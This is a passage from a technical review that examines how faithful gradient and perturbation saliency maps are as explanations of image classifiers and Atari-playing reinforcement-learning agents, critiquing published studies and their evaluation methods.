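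Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient. On Food-101, a dataset of photographs of dishes, accuracy with 90% of pixels removed was 83.14% for SmoothGrad, 78.36% for the gradient and 68.37% for the random ranking. The methods that did well were SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which computes their variance. This is odd because neither estimates the slope that SmoothGrad recovers. In the earlier example of a rippled line, the average squared derivative is 51, of which the ripple contributes 50. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, but did not explain why.

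The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. A retrained network can fill in scattered missing pixels from those that remain, but when a compact region is removed, it has no nearby pixels to use. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this by processing finished maps without using the network or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the classifier, but it often improved the scores. Blurrier masks were associated with better results across three image datasets, and also under ROAD, a variant of the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps on CIFAR-10 raised their score to about that of Grad-CAM.

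Grad-CAM may therefore rank high in such tests because it finds the right features, or simply because its coarse, smooth maps suit the tests. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Grad-CAM among the best methods on CIFAR-10, and integrated gradients among the poor ones despite its theoretical properties.

Another objection is that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been useless or redundant. They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which four were informative. With the worst possible ranking, accuracy after retraining stayed constant until 75% of the inputs were gone, as it should. Without retraining, accuracy fell early,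 which made the ranking look good. Redundancy remains a problem, however, because the original network may rely entirely on one of two redundant features, and a map that correctly identifies that feature would score badly.

### What changes for a policy

Breakout frames have no labels for the pixels that should matter to a move. The ball, the paddle, the remaining bricks and the score could all plausibly affect the action, whereas a classifier's map that misses the dog in a photograph of a dog is at least suspicious. The randomisation and shift tests need no labels, so they carry over directly to policies. Yona and Greenfeld's approach could also carry over, using a game in which only one of several objects affects the best action, though the policy would first have to learn to ignore the others.

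A classifier has one correct label per image, but a policy may have several equally good actions, so covering an object may change the action without changing the expected score. The effect would then be large when measured by agreement with the original action and zero when measured by game score. Remove-and-retrain is also harder to run on policies. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets, and their images were fixed. An agent collects its own training data, so removing pixels would also change which screens it reaches.

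These measures are poorly suited to small objects. A processed Atari frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and a ball two pixels wide and high covers four of them. If those four fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom while all the others keep their order, the Spearman correlation between the two maps is still 0.997. The smallest step in Hooker and colleagues' test would remove the 706 highest-ranked pixels, so if a map ranked the ball in its top tenth, the test would remove the ball along with 702 other pixels. Tests on policies need measures for individual objects, or a comparison of only the highest-ranked pixels.

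Stacked frames complicate the choice of baseline. A baseline of four black frames removes both the ball and its motion. Four copies of the newest frame keep the ball and remove only the motion, so integrated gradients from that baseline would show what the motion contributed. Adding signed values across frames also makes more sense for contributions than for sensitivities. The derivatives of the crude motion detector described earlier always sum to zero. When a white object stays still, gradient times input gives +1 for the newest frame and −1 for the one before, which correctly sum to zero. When the object has just arrived, it gives 1 and 0, which sum to 1.

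Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for a classifier. A policy has no obvious equivalent, because it assigns probabilities to its actions even on a black screen. Those probabilities may be arbitrary if black screens never occur in the game, and an attribution from that baseline would then explain how the current decision differs from an arbitrary response. A frame from the game with one object removed seems a better baseline, although it has to be made separately for each question.

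Many agents compute a value estimate and action scores from the same convolutional layers. If guided backpropagation mostly shows which image patches those layers let through, its maps for the value, for "left" and for "right" could look nearly the same, even when the outputs depend on different objects. A user can easily check this by making all three maps for the same observation. Researchers also have a separate dispute about guided backpropagation for such agents, which concerns what the maps look like during play.

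Grad-CAM distinguishes outputs better, but its resolution is low. In the DQN of Mnih and colleagues, the first layer reduces the 84×84 frame to a 20×20 grid, and the second reduces that to 9×9. Neighbouring cells of the last grid are eight pixels apart in the frame, and each responds to an area 20 pixels wide. When the ball comes within a few pixels of the paddle, both lie in the same cells and Grad-CAM can't separate them. It can't separate the stacked frames either, because the first layer mixes them.

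## Visual inspection of maps from trained agents

Researchers have mostly judged saliency maps of agents by eye. They overlay the map on the game, watch the agent play, and describe what it seems to respond to. This is a sensible way to start with an unfamiliar network, and it has exposed programming errors. But a bright patch on a car shows only that some output is sensitive to those pixels, and researchers usually infer much more than that.

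### Two streams in Enduro

Enduro is an Atari racing game in which the player overtakes other cars. In 2015, Wang and colleagues used it to illustrate their dueling network, in which shared convolutional layers feed two separate streams of fully connected layers. One stream outputs the value estimate V, and the other outputs an advantage A for each of the game's nine actions. They computed one map per stream:

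value map: |∂V(x)/∂x|

advantage map: |∂A(x, a*)/∂x|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage

Wang and colleagues overlaid both maps in red on the greyscale frame at two moments of play. At the first, no car was directly ahead. The value map was bright on the road, the score, and especially the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map was mostly dark. At the second, a car was immediately in front, and the advantage map was also bright. They concluded that the value stream had learned to attend to the road, and the advantage stream to attend only when cars are immediately ahead, to avoid collisions.

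The pattern is plausible. On an empty road, steering left or right makes little difference, so the advantages of all actions should stay near zero, and so should their derivatives. But "only" is a claim about every frame without a nearby car, and two frames aren't enough to support it. The contrast between the two advantage maps also depends on how they were scaled. If each map had been divided by its own largest value, the first would have looked as vivid as the second. Wang and colleagues describe the colour channels but not the scaling. A better test would sum the absolute advantage gradients in each frame of a long game and plot that sum against the distance to the nearest car.

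The phrase "so as to avoid collisions" describes a purpose that the derivatives do not show. Because the maps show absolute values, a network that steered into cars could produce the same map as one that steered around them. We know from the agent's score, not from the map, that it avoids cars. "Pays attention" here means that a derivative is large, since this network has no attention mechanism.

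### Score digits and divers

In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues included saliency maps in a tool for examining DQNs trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. They recorded 120,000 states per game and used t-SNE to plot them in two dimensions, placing states close together when they produced similar activations in the network's last hidden layer. Clicking on a point displayed the game frame and its saliency map. Users could therefore compare maps from many related states, which is better than looking at a few chosen frames.

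The best-known observation by Zahavy and colleagues concerns the score in Breakout. Clearing a screen of bricks earns 448 points. A second screen follows, identical except for the score, so the maximum is 896. The best networks of the time stopped at around 450. The group suspected that these networks had overfitted to the score digits and so failed to generalise to the second screen. Saliency maps from several games had large gradients on the digits, and the group took this as evidence that a DQN bases its estimates on the digits.

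The maps support the claim that the value estimate is sensitive to the score, but they don't show why agents stopped at 450. The score in Breakout tracks the number of bricks already destroyed, which helps predict future reward, so a good value estimate might well depend on it. An agent that rarely reached the second screen would also have had little practice there, regardless of how it used the score. Zahavy and colleagues also noticed that with few bricks left, the ball often settled into a fixed pattern of bounces that hit nothing, which could keep an agent from clearing even the first screen. They proposed training an agent that cannot see the score, which would be a direct test, but did not report doing so.

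In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues later changed the colours of Breakout's score display and of a wall, and found no measurable effect on the rewards of four kinds of agent. This does not settle the question, because recolouring the digits does not change the number they show. The agents also averaged between about 200 and 400 points, so most of the play was probably on the first screen, where Zahavy and colleagues' hypothesis predicts no failure.

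In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. Zahavy and colleagues showed three saliency maps of states with a diver on screen. In one, the diver was bright and the agent was shooting at it, and they wrote that the network had detected the diver but mistook it for an enemy. In another, the diver and an enemy were both bright, and in the third the diver was dark. They had better evidence that the agent had not learned to rescue divers, and the maps added little to it. The agent's value estimate did not rise when a diver was available or on board, and the agent never collected more than two divers, although the large reward requires six.

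*Exploratory Not Explanatory* cites the diver as an example of an unfalsifiable interpretation, because it is unclear what observation would refute a "misunderstanding". That seems slightly too harsh, since one could put an enemy, a diver or empty water at the same position and measure how often the agent fires. If it fired equally often at the enemy and the diver, and rarely at empty water, then "treats divers as enemies" would be a fair description. But the claim is testable only once someone states what the agent should do if it is true, and the caption does not include such a prediction.

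### Four agents, judged by eye

The most extensive inspection of gradient maps for agents is the 2020 study by Rosynski and colleagues. They compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and three combinations of these on four agents:

| Agent | Memory or input | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling double DQN | Last four frames | Breakout, Seaquest |
| Split-attention dueling network | Recurrent memory (LSTM) | Seaquest |
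| A3C, an actor-critic agent | Last three frames | Breakout, Seaquest |
| A3C with memory | Recurrent memory (LSTM) | Seaquest |

The split-attention agent was by far the best trained, with 9,521 points in Seaquest, and most of the conclusions refer to it.

Rosynski and colleagues call a highlight *stable* if it is visible in most frames of a video, and not stable if it appears in only every fourth or fifth frame or less often. A highlight visible in every third frame falls into neither category. The definition covers only how consistently a highlight appears across frames, not how much the map changes after a small change in the input. A procedure that outlined every object in each frame without using the network would therefore count as perfectly stable.

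By this standard, guided backpropagation gave the best results across agents and games. Plain gradients were very noisy, with the noise often mixed into the important features, and Rosynski and colleagues judged them very poorly suited to debugging. Some of their plain-gradient maps still showed recognizable features. For the split-attention agent, they could make out the nearly empty oxygen bar and the collected divers. For the A3C agent in Seaquest, the plain gradient of the value estimate was strong on fish at the submarine's depth and almost absent on fish elsewhere.

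Rosynski and colleagues had to multiply the gradients of A3C's action output by 250 to make them visible, while the gradients of the value estimate in the same network were visible without scaling. If they differentiated softmax probabilities, saturation in a confident policy could explain why the action gradients were so small. Differentiating the difference between two logits might have produced a visible map of the action without scaling.

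Some of the apparent stability also depends on scaling, because guided maps flash less when scaled over the whole video than frame by frame. Rosynski and colleagues preferred whole-video scaling for comparing the value and advantage streams, and suggested that faint frames correspond to states the agent has seldom visited. Small gradients could also come from saturation, where the agent is so familiar with a state that its output barely changes with the input. Counting earlier visits to similar states would distinguish the two explanations.

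Rosynski and colleagues also tried to detect learning early. After 325 episodes, when the split-attention agent was still choosing 75% of its actions at random, the variant of Grad-CAM that discards negative gradients already highlighted the fish and the submarine. The rewards did not show learning until about episode 1,500, so they estimate that the maps can reveal it up to five times sooner. The comparison does not include a map from episode 0. Since untrained networks can also outline objects, the highlights at episode 325 are evidence of learning only if they were absent or weaker before training.

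### Errors that the score did not reveal

The maps were most useful for finding mistakes in the code. Rosynski and colleagues had no reason to suspect a fault from the score of an early split-attention agent, which got between 3,000 and 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as much as a standard attention agent. When they mapped its two streams separately with guided backpropagation, the advantage stream looked as if it had learned something, but the gradients in the value stream were strong and chaotic. They looked for the cause and found that one layer of the value stream was connected wrongly and that the code merged the two streams incorrectly.

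An A3C agent with bidirectional memory layers failed to learn, and the gradients of its output with respect to the observation were all zero. Rosynski and colleagues then differentiated each layer in turn with respect to the observation, and found nonzero gradients for the first three layers but none beyond the bidirectional ones. When they replaced the bidirectional layers with ordinary LSTM layers, the agent immediately began to learn in the higher layers as well. The visualisations also led them to discover that frames were stacked incorrectly in the dueling double DQN.

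Inspection works well here because it is clear what a working network's gradients should look like. A network that plays from the screen must have some nonzero derivatives with respect to the screen in at least some states, and a value stream that shares its input with a working advantage stream shouldn't have gradients that look random. The engineer can also check the diagnosis by reading the code, and doesn't need to know whether the bright pixels correctly explain a particular move.

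Plain gradients are probably safer for finding a dead layer, although they are noisy. If they are exactly zero over many different observations, a connection is probably broken or saturated. A guided map can be blank because of the method itself, as in the two-pixel policy.

### Guided backpropagation and the randomisation result

Rosynski and colleagues also use their maps to defend guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the method's maps for image classifiers barely change when random numbers replace the trained weights, and compared the method to an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues reply that this does not seem to hold for policies.

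The clarity and stability of the maps are not evidence that they show what the agent relies on, since a method that partly reconstructs the image would also give clear, steady outlines. A guided map of the dueling double DQN's advantage stream in Seaquest is better evidence. It had strong gradients around a fish at the depth where the submarine stays, but hardly any around two fish at other depths. A convolutional filter responds to the same shape in the same way wherever it appears, so a pure edge detector should have outlined all three fish. The later layers must therefore have affected the map. The maps for the two streams also differed somewhat, for instance in how strongly they marked the agent's paddle in Breakout.

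Rosynski and colleagues dispute the weight randomisation test but do not report running it on any of their agents. In that test, Adebayo and colleagues changed the network while keeping the image fixed. The fish comparison looks at different parts of one image using the same network, so it cannot show how much of the map would remain without training. The comparisons between well and poorly trained agents come closer to showing this, because the better agents had sharper transitions between positive and negative gradients. However, these agents often differed in architecture too, and nobody measured the sharpness.

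Rosynski and colleagues' explanation of those transitions is surprisingly close to the claim they reject. Positive gradients on an object often had a ring of negative ones around them. (Guided backpropagation can still produce negative values at the pixels because no ReLU follows the final multiplication by the first layer's weights.) They liken this pattern to the Laplace operator, a standard edge detector with 4 at the centre of a small grid and −1 on each side, and suggest that training produces a similar detector for whole objects. This hypothesis would fit a map that mostly shows what the first layers respond to.

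So their evidence does not rebut the randomisation result, but it makes it unlikely that guided backpropagation only detects edges in these agents, which agrees with what Yona and Greenfeld later found for classifiers. Replaying the same video through each agent with its weights randomised from the output layer down would show how much of the saliency map comes from training, and would require no further training.

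The maps were least informative about the choice of action. Rosynski and colleagues regard Grad-CAM as specific to an action, so they expected it to emphasise the fish that the agent was about to attack or avoid. They found no visible relation between the highlights and the action taken, and suggest that averaging over all the feature maps hid it. A viewer could see that the network responded to fish in general, but not which fish mattered to the next move.

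### How researchers have used the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed the use of saliency maps as evidence about agents. They looked at 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of map and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them, all about Atari games. Every claim treated the bright regions as the agent's focus. Forty also offered an explanation of the behaviour, and three had support from a further experiment.

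| Kind of map | Claims | Offer an explanation | Tested by a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention layers in the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

The 21 Jacobian claims come from only four papers. Seventeen are from a single 2018 paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, which used a variant that the survey calls binary Jacobian saliency. The count is therefore a weak guide to how the wider field used gradient maps, because it mostly reflects one group's style of writing. In these papers, nobody had checked any of the claims based on gradients, but that does not mean the claims are false.

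Some of the explanations are elaborate. In Enduro, the player must overtake a set number of cars each day, and a counter shows how many remain. The 2018 paper reports that when 13 cars were left, the highlight moved from the cars to the counter, and concludes that the agent "celebrates in advance". The same map would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the value estimate becomes sensitive to the counter's digits because the expected reward changes as the counter approaches zero.

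For each of the three tested claims, a simple check of the agent's behaviour provided the decisive evidence. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps suggested that an agent had memorised its route. When the researchers put an extra pellet next to the route, the agent passed by without eating it. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of enemies, and the agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, and further games confirmed that it usually died of suffocation.

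Atrey, Clary and Jensen attribute the gap partly to cognitive bias. People understand games in terms of objects and causes, so they readily interpret a bright patch as "the ball" and a sequence of patches as "aiming". Choosing which frames to show makes this worse. If noise alone put bright pixels on the nearest enemy in 5% of frames, an agent that makes 900 decisions a minute would produce 45 apparently meaningful frames in that time, and a researcher looking for a good illustration would easily find one.

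### Statistics over many frames

A fixed set of frames and a numerical summary remove much of this freedom to choose. Beylier and colleagues assembled 50 observations per game, labelled the pixels of each object, and computed an *attention profile*, the share of the saliency map that falls on each object. They used the same observations throughout training and for every agent, so any change in the profile between two measurements must come from a change in the weights. The saliency method's tendency to mark edges or large objects affects every agent alike, so it largely cancels in comparisons between them.

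Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation rather than gradients. For an object o, the profile is

h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · Σ_{p∈o} R_p^(k)(x)

where N is 50, R_k(x) is the relevance of unit k in the last hidden layer to the network's output, and R_p^(k)(x) is the relevance of pixel p to that unit. The sum over k includes only the units that together account for 90% of the relevance. For gradient maps, they differentiated the same hidden layer with respect to the pixels, took absolute values, and added up the normalised results over each object.

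Researchers who compared saliency methods on a custom version of Pong, with 50 trained agents for each set of rules, preferred relevance propagation because its maps were sharper and fell more on the objects. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps all put more than 60% of their total saliency on the background. The background covers most of the screen, so this result is less bad for gradients than it sounds. If the objects covered 5% of the pixels and received 35% of the total, the average object pixel would still be about ten times as bright as the average background pixel. Preferring the map with the darkest background also assumes that the network doesn't respond to the background, and whether it does is one of the things a map is supposed to reveal.

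The profiles for the Atari games and Pong use the positive-only version of relevance propagation. *When Explanations Lie* found that in deep networks this version gives nearly the same result whichever output is being explained. The problem may be mild here, because these agents have only three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, and their profiles changed during training. But the profiles are better suited to comparing agents than to explaining why one agent preferred left over right. In the actor-critic agents, the hidden layer feeds both the value estimate and the choice of action, and the gradient version of the profile does not separate the two.

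In the largest experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents per algorithm on each of four Atari games. They compared two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, with DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of future rewards. In Breakout, saliency shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms before rewards improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share of the saliency profile rose back to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but only to about 20% in A2C and PPO.

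They then changed the colour of the bricks and compared the average reward with that in the normal game. During training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score and wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, harmed none of the agents. A large share of saliency on the bricks therefore coincided with a real dependence on their appearance, which a viewer could only have guessed from single maps.

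The group suspected the replay buffer, which stores the past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. Enlarging it from 100 steps to a million raised the share of saliency on the bricks from roughly 25% to 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with the recolouring. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each curve averages only three agents, so the buffer is probably only part of the explanation.

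The second experiment used the custom Pong, where the designers controlled the rewards. One version added a second ball that earned nothing but still received a share of the profile. Twenty trained agents per version then played 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls, and they mostly went for the ball with the larger share. The agents in the version with the unrewarded ball sometimes chased it, so its share of the profile corresponded to a real but unhelpful habit.

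Gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps reproduced the main patterns: similar profiles across algorithms at the start of training, different profiles at the end, the weight on bricks in DQN and QR-DQN, and the link between the rewards and the preferred ball in Pong. In a separate task with a simulated human arm, the gradient also showed more weight on the buttons when they moved around during training. The methods agree on trends and on differences between groups of agents, but they probably often mark different pixels in a single frame, since they place very different shares of their weight on the background. The agreement is still encouraging for the use of gradients, because averaging reduces their noise.

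A profile also has no separate category for an unexpected cue in the background, because someone has to choose and label the objects beforehand. The 50 observations exclude frames in which objects overlap, which probably removes some of the moments when the ball hits the paddle. Adding up pixels also does not capture distance and speed, which matter in most of these games but belong to no single object.

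### Turning a picture into a testable claim

Outside debugging, inspection can at most produce a hypothesis. Atrey, Clary and Jensen propose stating it in three parts: a set of objects is salient, the agent has therefore learned a certain representation, and this results in a certain behaviour. For the Enduro maps, the hypothesis could be that cars directly ahead are salient in the advantage map, so the agent has learned to detect a car in its path, and it therefore steers away from one.

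The map shows only the first part. If the second is true, moving the car to another lane should change the advantages, while repainting it should have little effect. If the third is true, the agent should steer left or right depending on where the gap is. The first part could be true of an agent that had memorised a sequence of moves for that stretch of road, even though the other two were false. When Atrey and colleagues altered the game state to test claims of this form, the maps were often a poor guide to what the agent had learned.

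## Gradients compared with the measured effect of changing the input

A gradient map predicts the effect of a slight change in a pixel, while a perturbation map shows the measured effect of a visible change. In 2021, Huber and colleagues noted a trend towards perturbation maps in work on agents. These maps can be computed from a network's inputs and outputs alone, so they work on any agent. Few experiments have compared the two kinds of map on the same policy, though many readers assume that perturbation maps are more faithful.

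### Blurring one region at a time

The best-known perturbation map for agents comes from Greydanus and colleagues. Their network receives one 80×80 greyscale frame per time step and carries earlier information in its memory. To test a location (i, j), they mix the frame I with a blurred copy A(I):

I′ = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ A(I)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The blur is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The mask M is largest at (i, j) and fades out around it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the rest of the frame stays sharp. If the ball in Pong is at that location, the blur smears it and leaves the policy less certain where it is. The score of the location is

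S(i, j) = ½‖z(I′) − z(I)‖²

which is half the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. For the value estimate, they use half the squared change in V.

Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 forward passes through the network. Greydanus and colleagues score every fifth pixel in each direction, giving a 16 × 16 grid, and enlarge the result to the size of the screen. One map therefore takes 257 forward passes, including one for the unaltered frame. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, so the blur method needs roughly 60 to 90 times as much computation if a backward pass is equivalent to two or three forward passes. For a 2,000-frame video, using gradients saves about half a million forward passes. SmoothGrad with 50 samples needs nearly as much computation as the blur method, so gradients save a lot of computation only if the maps are left noisy.

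The two kinds of map are closely related. Let δ = I′ − I be the change that the blur makes to the frame. To first order,

z(I′) − z(I) ≈ Jδ, so S(i, j) ≈ ½‖Jδ‖²

Greydanus and colleagues describe the difference in logits as a finite-difference approximation to the derivative in the direction of the blur. Every row of the Jacobian contributes to the score, whereas a gradient map shows one row.

The score also depends on the length of δ, which varies across the screen. Blurring a plain black area changes nothing, so the score there is exactly zero whatever the derivatives are. A two-by-two-pixel white ball loses about 93% of its brightness at full blur, but the inside of a large block of one colour barely changes. Part of the clean look of these maps therefore comes from the picture rather than the network, and the background would be just as dark in the map of an untrained policy.

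Greydanus and colleagues alter only the current frame, so the network's memory still holds what it extracted from earlier ones. They report that their Pong agent, while positioning its paddle for a winning shot, attends to little besides the paddle, "not even the ball". They infer that the agent exploits the game's predictability and has overfitted to its opponent. But the map would look the same if the agent relied heavily on the ball's position and remembered it from earlier frames. Blurring the ball in several consecutive frames would help distinguish these explanations.

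### The case against Jacobian maps

Greydanus and colleagues object that gradient methods can produce changes with no physical meaning. Moving an image along its gradient alters thousands of pixels at once and tends to make the image less realistic. They hypothesise that their blur-based maps are easier to interpret because a viewer can describe what a blur changes. Puri and colleagues repeat the objection and add that a gradient depends only on the function's shape close to the input. They also note that gradients are unavailable for programs that are not fully differentiable, such as the chess engine Stockfish.

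The evidence that perturbation gives better maps than the Jacobian consists of side-by-side pictures. In the notebook that Greydanus and colleagues published with their code, both methods are applied to the same Breakout frame, step 1,307 of a game that lasted 2,771 steps. A commented-out line gives the number of another frame, so they probably looked at more than one before choosing. The code sets the display strength separately for each map, with a parameter called "fudge_factor". In the Jacobian picture it is 1 for the policy and 15 for the value estimate, and in the perturbation picture it is 200 and 100. These settings make each picture legible, but readers can't compare brightness between the pictures, or between the policy and the value estimate within one picture.

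The Jacobian picture of the policy isn't a map of any single action either. The notebook starts the backward pass from the vector of logits itself, which gives

Σ_a z_a ∂z_a/∂x = ∂(½‖z‖²)/∂x

The Jacobian map is a sum of all the rows of the Jacobian, each weighted by its own logit. Adding 10 to every logit would therefore change the map without changing the policy or the Jacobian. The value map is an ordinary gradient and does not have this problem. The wide mask and coarse grid also smooth the perturbation map, while the Jacobian map has the full resolution of the frame. A fairer comparison would differentiate the gap between the logits of the chosen action and the runner-up, smooth the result to the resolution of the perturbation map, and scale both maps by a fixed rule. The gradient map might still look worse, but the difference would be smaller than in these pictures.

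The argument about unrealistic images is also weaker than it seems, because computing a gradient map doesn't change the observation. The Jacobian contains the derivative in every direction, including the direction of each blur. For Space Invaders, computing the Jacobian with six backward passes and multiplying it by the 256 different δ's would approximate the entire perturbation map. Someone who objects to the gradient's direction can therefore still use derivatives in a better one.

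Blurring produces unrealistic frames too. No frame of Pong contains a smeared ball, and a policy trained on sharp frames may react to the smear itself as well as to the loss of information. Puri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their method. It could remove the paddle from Pong, and it could remove the king from a chess position if they did not forbid it. A tiny step along the gradient stays very close to a real frame.

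A better reason to prefer perturbations is that they measure the effect of a larger change to the input. In the two-pixel policy, setting x2 to 0 reveals that the right logit depends on x2, which the gradient misses because of saturation. One could measure how often this matters in a real agent by comparing S with ½‖Jδ‖² at each location. If the two agreed, gradient maps would look noisy mainly because they show pixels one at a time. Otherwise, the network's response would be strongly nonlinear over the size of a blur. Greydanus and colleagues do not report this comparison.

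### Changes in logits and changes in the policy

Because the score uses logits, a common logit shift alters it as well. At the observation (0.5, 2), setting x2 to 0 changes the logits of the two-pixel policy from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the score is

½(0² + 1²) = 0.5

After adding 5·x2 to both logits, the same change takes them from (11, 11) to (1, 0), and the score is

½(10² + 11²) = 110.5

The original and altered networks have the same policy. Setting x1 to 0 gives a score of 0.5 with or without the shift, but the second pixel looks as important as the first in the original network and 221 times as important in the altered one.

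Subtracting the mean change over the actions removes the problem. The change for x2 is then (0.5, −0.5) in both networks and scores 0.25. Measuring changes in the probabilities also works, but saturation returns when the policy is confident. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because the maps looked sharper, but this does not show that the sharper parts affect the agent's choice.

A perturbation map, which measures the effect of changing the input directly, is not faithful to the policy unless the measured output reflects the policy's decision. The same is true of gradient maps. Some researchers have since retrained policies to make the policies' gradients match perturbation maps, which assumes that the perturbation maps are correct.

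### Planted pixels and non-expert viewers

The strongest evidence from Greydanus and colleagues is an experiment in which they knew what the agent relied on. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the most likely action under a strong expert agent's policy, and trained new agents to predict that policy from these frames. Control agents received random hints, so they had to use the game itself. After three million frames, both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

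In all three games tested (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), the perturbation maps had high scores on the hint pixels for the agents with useful hints, but not for the control agents. This is good evidence that the method can reveal reliance on an unexpected cue. The cue was easy to detect, though, because small bright pixels almost vanish when blurred, and these were at the top of the screen and encoded the answer. The experiment also gives little evidence on whether the method is better than gradients, because Greydanus and colleagues report no gradient maps for these agents, although computing them would have taken one backward pass per frame. A gradient map might have found the hints just as easily, or might have missed them if the network's response to a fully lit hint was saturated.

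They also showed videos of the two Breakout agents to 31 students, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 students (35.5%) correctly chose the control agent and 48.4% chose the agent with useful hints. With maps, 18 students (58.1%) chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the other. Each time, 16.1% couldn't tell. When asked what the agent with useful hints mainly looked at, 67.7% named the ball before seeing the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels afterwards.

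Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may explain some of the improvement, but it could hardly explain the switch from the ball to the hints. The students could evidently read the maps. Some still chose the ball because in some frames the map highlighted both. The study had no group that saw gradient maps, so we don't know whether 18 students would have picked out the control agent from those.

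### Maps for whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, change one object at a time instead of one region. A program finds the objects by sliding a small picture of each type across the screen and looking for matches, a technique called template matching. For each object, they paint over it in the background colour to get a new state s_o, and compute

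w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

A positive w means that the estimated reward falls when the object disappears, and the paper calls such an object "good". A negative w marks a "bad" object, such as a threatening ghost. The sign and the named object make this much easier to read than a gradient map. The paper reports that k objects require 2k forward passes, but k + 1 are enough because the original frame needs only one.

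Iyer and colleagues also compared their map with a gradient map on a single frame of Ms. Pac-Man. They found the gradient map vague and could not tell from it why the agent went right. The object map is clearer, as it must be, because it can highlight only objects for which someone supplied a template. If the agent relied on a part of the background without a template, the map would not show it. The calculation also uses a single Q-value, so it mixes the value of the state with the preference for the action.

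They tested their maps on 40 participants. In a matching task, participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three frames of an object map came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. In a prediction task, one group saw object maps and the other saw ordinary screenshots before guessing the agent's next move. The group with object maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%, but the difference was not significant.

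The two groups differed more on individual trials. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the screenshot group, 75% expected her to go for the cherry, while 60% of the group with maps correctly predicted that she would go down. The maps seem to have helped when the agent did not behave as a person would. But this is more a hypothesis for further study than a result, because the group with maps did significantly better in only two of the ten trials, and the screenshot group did significantly better in one.

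### SARFA and the chosen action

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, to isolate the effect on one chosen action â. It can use any perturbation, such as removing a chess piece or blurring part of an Atari frame. SARFA first passes the Q-values through a softmax to get P(s, â) and measures how far this falls in the perturbed state s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

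SARFA then applies a separate softmax to the remaining actions and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results before and after the perturbation. D is zero if the other actions keep the same relative probabilities, and grows as these change. The final score combines the two:

K = 1/(1 + D)

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

For the right action in the two-pixel policy, setting x2 to 0 gives Δp = 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23. There is only one other action, so D = 0, K = 1 and S ≈ 0.38. Adding the same term to both logits raised the earlier score from 0.5 to 110.5, but it does not change S.

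The factor K is meant to reduce the score of features that mainly affect other actions, but it does this only when Δp is fairly large. With Δp = 0.3, reducing K from 1 to 0.5 lowers S from 0.46 to 0.375. With Δp = 0.05, the same reduction lowers S only from 0.095 to 0.091. For weak effects the score is therefore close to 2Δp, almost regardless of what happens to the other actions. SARFA also applies a softmax to the Q-values, although a Q-network agent simply chooses the action with the largest Q-value. Multiplying all the Q-values by 10 would leave the agent's choices unchanged but could alter the SARFA map considerably.

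The evidence that SARFA highlights the right things comes mostly from chess. Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's ranking agreed with their majority vote better than the scores of Greydanus and colleagues or Iyer and colleagues did. In the study with forty chess players, participants solved 56.67% of puzzles without a map, 40.84% with maps based on Greydanus and colleagues' score, and 24.60% with maps based on object saliency. The paper describes the object saliency maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts its figures. A map that highlights pieces unrelated to the tactic can evidently make players do worse. Agreement with experts shows that a map is sensible as chess commentary, but Stockfish might choose the same move for other reasons.

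SARFA perturbs the input by removing features, so it can't show that an empty square mattered, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge. It also tests each feature separately. If either of two pieces is enough to make a move work, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

### Five perturbation methods on four games

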